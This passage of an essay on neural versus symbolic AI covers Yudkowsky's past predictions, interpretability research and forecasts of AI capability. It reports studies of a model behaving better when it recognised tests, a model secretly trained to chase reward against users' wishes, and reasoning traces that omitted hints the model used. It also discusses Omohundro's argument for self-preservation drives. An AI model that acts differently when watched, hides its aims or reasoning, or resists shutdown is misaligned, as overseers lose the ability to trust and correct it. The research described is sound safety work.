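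Neural networks tend to be systematic, but they aren't always. A network can fail to handle the number four if its training left four out, and Fodor would say that no mind does that. Symbolic systems don't guarantee systematicity either. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that somebody can write a symbolic system that allows *a* in the first position but not in the second. This would take an extra, unmotivated rule, so they claim only that symbolic systems are systematic by default. The two designs therefore differ in degree, because a network needs training to avoid such gaps, while a symbolic system has them only if someone adds a rule that creates them.

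These results don't explain why people are systematic, which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's question. Language models learn from text that systematic people wrote, so their success can't show how a mind becomes systematic without learning from others who already are. We don't need to answer that question to find out whether a network can be generally intelligent.

### Should engineers add symbols?

Fodor and Pylyshyn ended by listing four options for connectionists. They could deny that thoughts have structure, or accept the structure but keep association as the only mental process. They could treat networks as a way of implementing symbolic systems. Or they could limit networks to the parts of thinking that consist of statistical inference, which Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted were a large share. That doubt has held up poorly, because language models learned nearly everything by statistical prediction.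 The third option, implementing symbolic systems, has held up best, although nobody had to supply the symbolic system.

Marcus concluded that engineers should combine networks with explicit symbol manipulation, and Woydt and colleagues call such hybrid designs particularly promising. Hinton disagreed, telling European officials that putting more money into symbolic methods would be a huge mistake, like investing in petrol engines when electric cars had arrived.

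Both sides now claim support from the fact that language models write and run programs. A Python program is a set of symbols that a machine manipulates by explicit rules. In a July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus argued that models that call a Python interpreter are the hybrids he had recommended for years. His opponents say that the model learned to program from examples, as it learned everything else, and that it determines when a program would help and what the program should do. They compare the interpreter to a calculator, which is a tool and not part of its user's mind.

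In a June 2025 paper, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023. The models did well with a few discs but collapsed as more were added, even when the researchers gave them the procedure to follow. Marcus saw this as the old failure to generalise outside the familiar range. Critics replied that the test measured whether models would write out long lists of moves, and that the same models could write a short program that lists all 32,767 moves for 15 discs. The models have the general rule, since they can write the program, but they can't be relied on to carry out a rule a thousand times without running code.

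Small error rates add up over long chains of steps. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps correctly about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If something catches each mistake and the model gets up to three attempts at each step, the chance of failing at any one step falls to one in a million, and the model almost always finishes. An interpreter prevents the errors, and a proof checker catches them. Woydt and colleagues asked for similar checking when they criticised Lake and Baroni's network for answering in one go, without testing its guesses about the rules against the examples. They thought a systematic learner must be able to propose, test and correct rules, and they credited reasoning models with important progress in that direction.

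The International Mathematical Olympiad provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison between systems that use formal tools and models that work in ordinary language. In 2024, Google DeepMind entered a system that wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts only valid steps, together with a geometry program that combined a language model with a symbolic reasoner. They solved four of the six problems and reached the silver-medal standard, after people had translated the problems into formal language. The models that reached gold a year later solved five, working in ordinary language without a checker. This shows that models can reason at that level without formal tools, but not that the tools were a handicap, because many other things improved in that year.

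Proof checkers have remained useful for a different purpose, verifying proofs written by AI. In December 2026 Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents from Google DeepMind, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, and that a computer had checked the main theorems. Automatic checking is valuable when machines can write proofs faster than people can read them, regardless of which side was right about how the mind works.

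Fodor and Pylyshyn noted that people can understand more complicated sentences if they have more time or a pencil and paper. They took this as evidence that the underlying ability is unlimited and only memory holds it back. They thought connectionist networks could never show this pattern, because the only way to give a network more memory was to add units, which changes the network. That was true of the networks of 1988, but a language model that writes out its working and reads it back, or saves its notes in a file, gets more memory without any change to its weights. It does better with these aids than without them, as people do, and by Fodor and Pylyshyn's own reasoning that is a reason to credit it with the underlying ability.

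## Were early writers on general AI right to distrust neural networks?

Fodor, Marcus and other critics of connectionism questioned what a network could learn and represent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also wanted general AI to be safe, raised two more objections. He argued that a network's resemblance to the brain is no reason to expect it to have the brain's abilities, and that a trained network is opaque, so its makers can't check its goals or its reasoning.

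### From "flat wrong" to lemon glazing

In September 1998 Emmanuel Charpentier told a mailing list that artificial neural networks were so simple, yet so effective at some tasks, that it was easy to predict they would develop memory, analogy, imagination and intuition. Yudkowsky replied in *Classical AI vs. connectionism* (1998) that symbolic AI and connectionism were both "flat wrong". He wrote that thought does not appear by itself when a program manipulates symbols or when somebody builds a network, but "has to be programmed BY HAND with LOTS OF HARD WORK". His example was Copycat, Hofstadter's program for letter puzzles, which breaks analogy into elements such as bonds and groups.

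Charpentier's forecast was much closer. Language models draw analogies on almost any subject, though nobody coded the bonds and groups into them. One detail of Yudkowsky's plan has held up. He expected his AI to use conventional algorithms for arithmetic or chess the way a person uses a pocket calculator, which is roughly how language models now use the programs they write.

By 2008 his argument was more careful. In a blog post on logical and connectionist AI, he complained that people who heard about his job often asked whether he built neural networks or expert systems, as if those were the only options. He thought this supported the bad argument that neural networks would succeed because they were the opposite of logical AI, which had failed for decades. "Ten thousand failures don't tell you what will work," he wrote. He was right that there were other options. In language processing,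 statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules long before neural networks became common there.

In a companion post, Yudkowsky compared people who expected a network to be intelligent because it was parallel and distributed, like a brain, to an alchemist who covers lead with lemon glazing because gold is also yellow. The glazing doesn't turn the lead into gold, and an earthworm's brain is also parallel and distributed. He added that a network trained by back-propagation resembles biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim.

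The tone is scornful, but the claims are hedged. He wrote that neural networks had been "failing" for 30 years, but he put the word in quotation marks and explained that he meant "not yet succeeding". He added, "I don't think this particular raw fact licenses any conclusions in particular." He also praised a robot that learned to run in about a minute using some 20 artificial neurons, each with its own name and equation, because its builders knew exactly how it worked.

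### Sound logic, poor guide

The argument is logically valid. Two things can share one property and differ in every other, so a network's web of connections does not show that it will think.

But researchers in 2008 were choosing between methods, none of which had been proven to work. The brain showed that some arrangement of neuron-like units, with connections that change through experience, can be generally intelligent. There was no similar example for theorem provers, or for the kind of program Yudkowsky hoped to design. That was a good reason to put more effort into networks, even though it left open how large they had to be and how to train them.

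Yudkowsky preferred another explanation of the brain's abilities. Evolution had spent a very long time improving its design, and perhaps neurons were only the material available. Airplanes seemed to support this, since the Wright brothers' calculations showing that theirs would fly did not mention birds. This is partly right, because the transformer owes little to neuroscience. But the Wrights also tested about 200 model wings in a wind tunnel, and deep learning advanced mostly through similar experiments, well ahead of any theory.

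In the same post, Yudkowsky mocked a plan to estimate the brain's computing power, imagined as 10¹⁷ operations a second, then buy a computer to match and wait for intelligence. Running at that speed for 20 years, or about 6 × 10⁸ seconds, a computer would perform 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands, so the match may be luck. Yudkowsky also asked what reason, apart from the example of the brain, anyone had to think that computing power had much to do with intelligence. That was a fair question in 2008, but the scaling experiments of 2020 answered it by showing that performance improved predictably with computation.

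Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, listed this plan among five ways of trying to build AI without understanding intelligence:

| Proposal | Yudkowsky's view in 2008 | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the brain's computing power and run the best neural networks | No prediction that it would work | Closest to what succeeded |
| Wait for the internet to become complex enough | No prediction that it would work | No intelligence emerged, but the internet's text trained language models |
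| Enter a huge number of common-sense facts | No prediction that it would work | Cyc did not become generally intelligent |
| Scan a human brain and copy it | Would eventually work | Nobody has come close |
| Evolve an AI | Would eventually work, perhaps on a computer the size of the Moon | Nobody has tried on that scale |

He conceded that a belief in such methods was "not necessarily false", so the list did not rule out the first proposal. But the two proposals he expected to work have produced nothing so far, while a different one worked.

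By 2013 Yudkowsky accepted a better analogy with the brain, based on how it works rather than how it looks. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of a discussion in which he and Luke Muehlhauser defended the plans of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky said it was very plausible that most of the brain's cortex does more or less the same thing everywhere, and that if an artificial vision system worked the way human vision does, he would much more strongly expect it to be able to do many other things. Something similar later happened with the transformer. Engineers built it for translation and then used much the same design for pictures, speech and robot control, though they had not copied the cortex.

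### What did he predict?

People still argue about whether Yudkowsky predicted that neural networks would fail. His critics rely largely on the tone of his 2008 writing. He also wrote that he was "no fan of neurons" and that he was emphatically not using neural networks. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner collected such remarks and asked whether anyone who expected the deep-learning revolution could plausibly have written them. Clara Collier reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares. She said that he, like mainstream researchers, was highly sceptical of neural networks for years, and she gave him credit for admitting the mistake.

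Some critics add that in about 2015 Yudkowsky said on Facebook that deep learning was not the main road to general AI and that symbolic AI was more likely to get there. This claim should carry almost no weight. It comes from a commenter called Yarrow, who repeated it in the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. In January 2026, after finding the old comments, Yarrow added a note saying that they had misremembered important details and that readers should treat the recollection as unreliable. The part about symbolic AI also fits badly with Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, where he said that traditional symbolic systems would not become generally intelligent "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon".

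Yudkowsky's defenders say that he was attacking bad reasons for optimism and worrying about opacity. Gwern Branwen, who argued early that scaling would work, says that Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work and was mistaken only about timing, as was nearly everyone. In 2008 even an enthusiastic laboratory's best result was winning a contest to read handwritten digits. Muehlhauser also said in 2013 that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", so MIRI was not counting on machine learning to fail.

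"Never" is too strong, though. The 1998 message says that thought does not materialise inside a neural network and that people have to program it by hand, which is hard to read as a point about timing. The 2008 posts make no such forecast, but they show what he thought was worth working on, and he judged that badly.

His later statements are clearer. In 2021 he told the researcher Richard Ngo that the evidence so far had not convinced him that simply enlarging GPT to 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, roughly the number of connections in a human brain, would give human-equivalent performance. Models with probably far fewer weights now write software and prove theorems, though developers also added reinforcement learning rather than only enlarging the models. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he used to say stacking more transformer layers would not lead all the way to general AI, and that GPT-4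 had already gone further than he expected the approach to reach. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes.

Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, argued under the fundraiser that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning was "never a crux" for Yudkowsky. In Sabien's account, some of Yudkowsky's guesses about designs were wrong, but his main claim was that any sufficiently capable AI would be very hard to make safe. Sabien thinks deep learning makes matters worse, because developers understand a trained network less well than they would a machine they had designed part by part. The concession to Fridman does not affect that argument, which depends on whether trained networks are opaque.

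### Working without being understood

*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* begins with a man who admires neural networks because they solve problems and nobody has any idea how. Yudkowsky answered that this ignorance is a fact about the observer, so it can't be what makes the network work. He also wrote that people who built an AI without understanding it could not predict that it would do anything good, and that without insight, even hopes of success are usually unjustified.

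Readers objected to that last step at the time. One expected that AI would need a lot of tweaking that nobody understood. Robin Hanson, the economist who ran the blog, replied that some systems are just a mass of details, and that people can overrate insight as easily as underrate it. When the website LessWrong published a rerun of the post in 2012, a reader wrote, "You can build things you don't understand." The objectors were right, since neural networks worked despite being opaque.

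"Understanding" a neural network can mean understanding the training method or understanding the trained network. Engineers understand gradient descent very well, but they lack an explanation of what the finished weights do. Yudkowsky sometimes asked only for an understanding of the method. He was unimpressed that Google's translation team included no Arabic speakers, because the team understood its algorithm, just as Deep Blue's programmers didn't have to play good chess. He even wrote in 2008 that a neural network is in one way easier to analyse than a logical AI, because more of the thinking happens on the chip, where he could look at it, and less in the head of the person who types in the symbols.

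In a book chapter published the same year, he also called for understanding the finished network. He wrote that neural networks are opaque and "cannot easily be rendered unopaque", and that their developers had not been thinking about long-term safety. He feared the field would end up with powerful, mature methods that nobody could use to build a safe AI without redoing decades of work.

In the 2013 discussion, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked whether a safe AI could include a learned vision module whose internal workings nobody understood. Yudkowsky said he was "basically happy" with that, provided people understood the learning algorithm and the module only supplied information. He was nervous about learned parts that chose actions, and much more nervous about those that could change the system itself. He thought engineers might be able to reuse parts of a big opaque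 system inside a safe one, but probably could not make the whole opaque system safe afterwards.

He also explained why testing was no substitute. If someone draws 1,000 times from a barrel without a failure, he would accept that the next draw from that barrel has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing. But if an AI behaves well in 10,000 simulations and then runs in the real world, the real-world run is like a draw from a different barrel, so the simulations don't justify the same confidence.

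Deep learning went the way he liked least. In an agent built on a language model, the same network interprets the situation and chooses the action, with no separate, carefully designed decision-maker. Developers train it by reinforcement learning to choose better actions. The worry about testing has also turned out to be practical. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during safety tests that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers reduced the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

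### How far can anyone see inside?

Anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight. The difficulty is working out what the weights do together. A common explanation is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons. Two neurons are enough for three concepts:

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
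| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for A, a later unit multiplies the activity of each neuron by A's own number for that neuron and adds the results. The total is 1 if A is present and −0.5 if B or C is, so a unit that ignores negative totals responds only to A. The tests for B and C work the same way. The scheme gets less accurate when several concepts appear at once, though this matters little if they rarely do. But a person watching only neuron 1 can't tell B from C, because the neuron goes negative for both. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found that small networks learn arrangements like this when the concepts are rare enough.

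Researchers therefore looked for the patterns instead of the neurons. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained a second network to describe the activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet as a combination of up to 34 million features, with only a few active at a time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, other languages and pictures. When the researchers forced this feature to be highly active, the model described itself as the bridge. The list of features was incomplete. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers could confidently identify features for only about 60 per cent.

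Even if we know what each feature responds to, we may not know how a model reaches an answer, which involves a great many features in many layers. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum while another computed the last digit exactly. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. The tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

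So Yudkowsky was right that nobody could easily make networks transparent, but partial inspection is possible and can reveal goals. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic secretly trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring system used in training would reward, even when users would not want it. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The training data included documents about the flaws in the scoring system, so an aim that arose by accident would probably be harder to find.

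People can also inspect language models in a way few expected in 2008, by reading the reasoning the models write out. This reasoning is helpful but incomplete. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

Yudkowsky proposed understanding intelligence first and then designing an AI whose workings were clear from the start. MIRI tried a version of this. In 2018 it announced a search for new foundations for AI that would be transparent by design and could replace gradient descent. At the end of 2020 Soares, who ran MIRI, wrote that the effort had largely failed. No other group has produced a general AI of that kind either.

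## What can be argued about designs that do not exist yet?

Yudkowsky, Charpentier and the people who looked for a replacement for gradient descent all made claims about machines that nobody had built. Researchers who have studied such claims found that experts have not been very accurate.

### How earlier predictions did

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sorts predictions into four types. Some give a date, some describe a scenario, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI becomes cheap to copy, and some propose a plan, such as building an AI by scanning a brain. The fourth type, called issues and metastatements, points out a problem with an approach or declares it impossible. Most classic critiques of AI designs are of this type. They seldom come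 with a date, so it is hard to say when one has failed.

Predictions with dates did badly. Of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, 95 included a date for AI's arrival. The experts' dates had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27, and over a third of all the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and colleagues thought this unsurprising, because experts judge well when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right, but someone forecasting general AI may wait decades to find out.

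Armstrong and colleagues also compared the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, with Dreyfus's critique *Alchemy and AI* (1965). The proposal predicted that ten people working for one summer could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction. It was careful and well argued, and the conference's organisers included McCarthy, Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. *Alchemy and AI* was a scornful paper by a philosopher with no background in computing. A reader judging by expertise would have trusted the Dartmouth proposal, but Dreyfus was much closer to the truth. Armstrong and colleagues think he was often right for the right reasons, for instance about ambiguity in language, and went wrong mainly by pushing his claims too far, as when he wrote that "the boundary may be near". They conclude that the experts should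 have been less certain and should have watched whether the cycle of early success, excitement and stalling that Dreyfus described kept repeating.

That advice is sound, but the case doesn't show how to recognise a good critic in advance. Armstrong and colleagues chose five famous predictions, and Dreyfus's is famous partly because it did well. A critic who answers "no" to every question about AI will be right as long as progress is slow. Dreyfus's record on details was also mixed. A chess program beat him in 1967, two years after he had played down what such programs could do.

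Muehlhauser (2016) asked whether he would have believed the sceptics if he had been alive at the time. After reading histories of the field and tracking down the original predictions, he guessed, without confidence, that Dreyfus would have persuaded him. He also found that people exaggerate the early hype. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying this. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42 per cent expected adult-level AI to take more than 50 years. Many experts were cautious, so a contemporary could have reached a sensible view without relying on Dreyfus.

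### Theorems and small experiments

To do more than guess, a critic needs an argument that applies to machines not yet built. A theorem does this best because it covers every machine in the class it defines. For example, no future perceptron without hidden units will compute XOR. But theorems mislead people who apply them outside that class, often without noticing.

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that no machine can match a mind. Any consistent formal system that contains arithmetic has a true sentence it can't prove, and Lucas thought a person could see that the sentence was true. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this argument tacitly assumes a running program behaves like an ideal reasoner that instantly proves everything its axioms imply. Real programs make mistakes and contradict themselves, as people do. Another theorem shows that no learning method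 beats all others in every possible world. This doesn't rule out general intelligence, because a machine could still outdo every human in every situation that humans ever meet.

In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues used complexity theory to argue that no practical method can learn humanlike behaviour from examples. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, replied that their proof depends on allowing arbitrary patterns of behaviour, and that nobody has shown that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest of these. Minsky and Papert had made a similar assumption when they treated parity as typical of useful problems.

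Experiments on small systems carry over to future designs less reliably than theorems do. McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot how to add 1 when it learned to add 2, and large models still lose old abilities when developers train them carelessly. But small networks also got stuck in poor solutions, and that problem shrank as networks grew. A single small experiment can't show whether a problem will persist or shrink. An experimenter who varies the size of the system can see how the problem changes, and can extrapolate with more confidence if its cause doesn't depend on size. Tesauro and Janssens found that training time on parity roughly quadrupled with each extra bit, and their finding held up for that reason.

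Even testing a design at a range of sizes can miss something that appears only at larger sizes. GPT-2 could learn very little from a few examples in its prompt, but GPT-3, which had a similar design and was a hundred times larger, could learn from them on many tasks.

### What brains and evolution can show

The brain was a good reason to try neural networks, but it gave little guidance on how to build an intelligent machine. Brooks used evolution to infer the order in which to build one, and Minsky used it to infer how much computation the search would take. Both were misled because engineers could use gradients and learn from human writing, which evolution could not do.

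Analogies with the brain are also hard to judge as right or wrong. Armstrong and colleagues tried to extract testable predictions from Searle's Chinese room. One was that a team building an AI from brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than a team programming one in the usual way. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge. Neural networks have since become the dominant approach, but they run on ordinary computers, and Searle held that simulating a brain on a computer does not produce understanding. Whether the prediction came true depends on whether a simulated neuron counts as a brain-like component, which nobody settled beforehand.

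### Trends

A measured trend is useful when nobody understands why a system improves, because it needs no theory. Armstrong and colleagues suggest judging whether a trend is likely to continue by asking whether it would still have appeared if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, passes this test fairly well, since it survived several changes of technology. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's broader law of accelerating returns, which covers evolution as well as computers, fails it because a few more or fewer asteroid impacts would have moved its dates by millions of years.

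Kurzweil's computing trends held up better than his judgement of them. Nine volunteers judged 42 per cent of the predictions he made in 1999 for 2009 to be true or weakly true. A review that Kurzweil commissioned found 102 out of 108 correct.

People also tend to extrapolate trends too cautiously when a field speeds up. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems. The best model then scored about 7 per cent, and the forecasters expected about 13 per cent by June 2022. The actual score was 50 per cent.

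Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish progress by grind, which comes from more work and resources and is fairly predictable, from progress by insight, which isn't. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis. AI systems that had improved largely through grind, meaning more computation, data and engineering, helped prove it in November 2026. So a forecaster can't safely assume that progress by grind will stop where insight seems necessary.

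### Claims about any capable agent

Some arguments try not to depend on an AI's design. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources. For example, a machine whose only goal is to win at chess would win more often with a faster computer and could not win if somebody switched it off.

Armstrong and colleagues divide this into a weak claim, that an ordinary design could develop such drives, and a strong claim, that it very probably would. They think the weak claim is nearly certain. The strong claim needs further assumptions, and as a counterexample they point out that many intelligent people turn down power and make no effort to become more rational.

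Omohundro also relied on a theorem that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Suppose somebody prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink they like better. A trader can lead them round this circle for ever, taking three pennies each time. But a person would notice after a few rounds and refuse to trade, without becoming perfectly consistent, and an AI might do the same.

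Arguments that don't mention a design still apply when the field changes from logic to neural networks. This is why Sabien could say that Yudkowsky's wrong guesses about designs didn't affect his main claim. For the same reason, these arguments can't show which designs will become capable.

### Using several reference points

In January 2022 Steinhardt proposed combining these kinds of evidence, which he called "anchors". The main ones were current machine-learning systems, humans, and thought experiments about an ideal optimiser. Each is misleading alone. Someone looking only at 2018 systems would not have expected a model to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, although humans do this all the time. Thought experiments can suggest behaviour that earlier systems were too weak to show, such as acting well only during training, but they are a poor guide to how likely it is. Steinhardt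 wanted forecasters to give each anchor some weight. There is no formula for the weights, so two careful people can still disagree, though they can see where they disagree.

In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then best known for theoretical work, argued that researchers should take seriously the possibility of "prosaic" general AI, built from roughly the methods of the day with no new insight into how intelligence works. He found this plausible partly because evolution, a simple process, had produced humans. He also thought the possibility deserved attention because people could already study the problems of general AI built from known methods, but could do little about a machine whose principles nobody had discovered.

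That second reason supports working on the assumption even if it is probably false. The assumption also turned out to be a good forecast. Although the transformer did not appear until 2017, gradient descent, large neural networks and reinforcement learning already existed. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and video game players on people's choices between pairs of behaviours, and this method later became a standard part of training language models.

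### The argument from accumulating errors

LeCun's best-known argument against language models looks like a theorem. In talks from 2023 onwards he pointed out that such a model writes one token after another and can't take any of them back. Let *e* be the probability that a new token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

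If *e* is 1 per cent and the answer is 500 tokens long, a little under a page, this is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, so fewer than one answer in a hundred would be correct. LeCun concluded that the design was doomed and that only a major redesign could fix it.

The arithmetic is correct, but multiplying the same number 500 times assumes that errors are independent. An error rate of 1 per cent means 500 errors in 100 answers of 500 tokens each. If five of those answers contain 100 errors each, the other 95 are flawless.

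The formula also assumes that errors are permanent. A model can't delete a token, but it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. Suppose at each step a model on the right track has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, and a model on the wrong track has a 20 per cent chance of recovering. In the long run it is on the wrong track 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) of the time, or about 5 per cent, and this share does not grow with the length of the answer.

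A defender of LeCun could say that *e* was always meant to count only errors that no later token can repair. The formula then holds as long as *e* stays constant, but there is no longer any reason to put *e* at 1 per cent. If a model slips on 1 per cent of tokens and repairs 99 of every 100 slips, *e* is 0.0001, and 95 per cent of 500-token answers survive. Under 1 per cent survive at 50,000 tokens, so long answers are still a problem, but only at lengths a hundred times greater. The length at which real systems start to fail has to be measured, and since 2024 developers have increased it by training models to check their own work and backtrack. That training could be called a redesign, though the models still write one token at a time, which is the feature LeCun blamed.

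### How long a task can a model finish?

METR measures something close to the quantity in dispute. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives a model the same tasks, and estimates the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

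An agent may write a million tokens during such a task. If it does, and half of its attempts succeed, it makes a fatal error about once in 1.4 million tokens. At LeCun's 1 per cent per token, half of all attempts would have failed by the 69th token. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord found that METR's earlier data roughly fit a constant chance of failure per minute of task, the pattern LeCun's formula predicts. But the chance fell from one generation of models to the next, so it was not fixed by the design.

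The horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early progress on METR's chart therefore looks more impressive than it was.

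The pace has also quickened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. It is now about 110 days (3.6 months). Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. By November 2026 the slowdown had not happened.

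Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how hard such numbers are to use. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her software forecasts much too conservative because a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure is close to her January forecast, but it comes from a different set of tasks, so neither forecast has been cleanly tested.

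### Work that nobody can check automatically

The larger question is how far the horizon applies to work outside the test. Reinforcement learning is easiest on tasks whose answers a program can check, and METR's long tasks are of that kind. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify.

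METR has begun to test models on such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and technologist Ramez Naam compares benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. The comparison uses the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam reports that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about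 12 and 9 minutes.

Part of that gap may come from the comparison itself. Naam acknowledges objections that the benchmark index may be a poor basis for the estimate and that some of the tasks staff give to models may be impossible. But these problems would have to account for a factor of more than a hundred. More likely, real work is also much harder for models than a well-defined task with a checkable answer, because nobody has spelled out what counts as success. If so, METR's data refute LeCun's claim that errors must accumulate fatally within a page, but they don't show that models can be left alone with an ordinary job for 27 hours.

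### Will present designs be enough?

In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. The survey had 475 respondents, mostly academics, who answered before most of the progress of the past two years.

The doubters give different reasons. LeCun thinks predicting text cannot teach a machine how the physical world behaves, and left Meta to start a company that builds models of the world from video and other sensory data. Sutton objects that language models don't learn from their own experience. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the two students behind AlexNet, said in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research, because models generalise far worse than people. OpenAI's pretraining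 results show that the gains from pretraining had not run out, but they don't refute him, because the speed-up seems to have come partly from better methods.

The most confident people on the other side argue, less directly, that present designs don't have to become generally intelligent if they can do the research that finds whatever is missing. Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speedup to AI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

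The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, responded by shortening its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. Before METR's assessment, the most bullish of them had given this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

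The evidence for this forecast is hard for outsiders to weigh. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A company's research could also speed up on the parts that a program can check and then stall on choosing what to try next.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make roughly this objection, though they are not AI sceptics in the older sense. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being a separate kind of intelligent being. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), all three expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the effects. They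 see a "growing chasm" between what AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

Each of these positions implies that certain things should not happen:

| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| LeCun: a machine needs a model of the world learned from more than text | A system trained mainly on text plans well in unfamiliar physical situations with little extra data |
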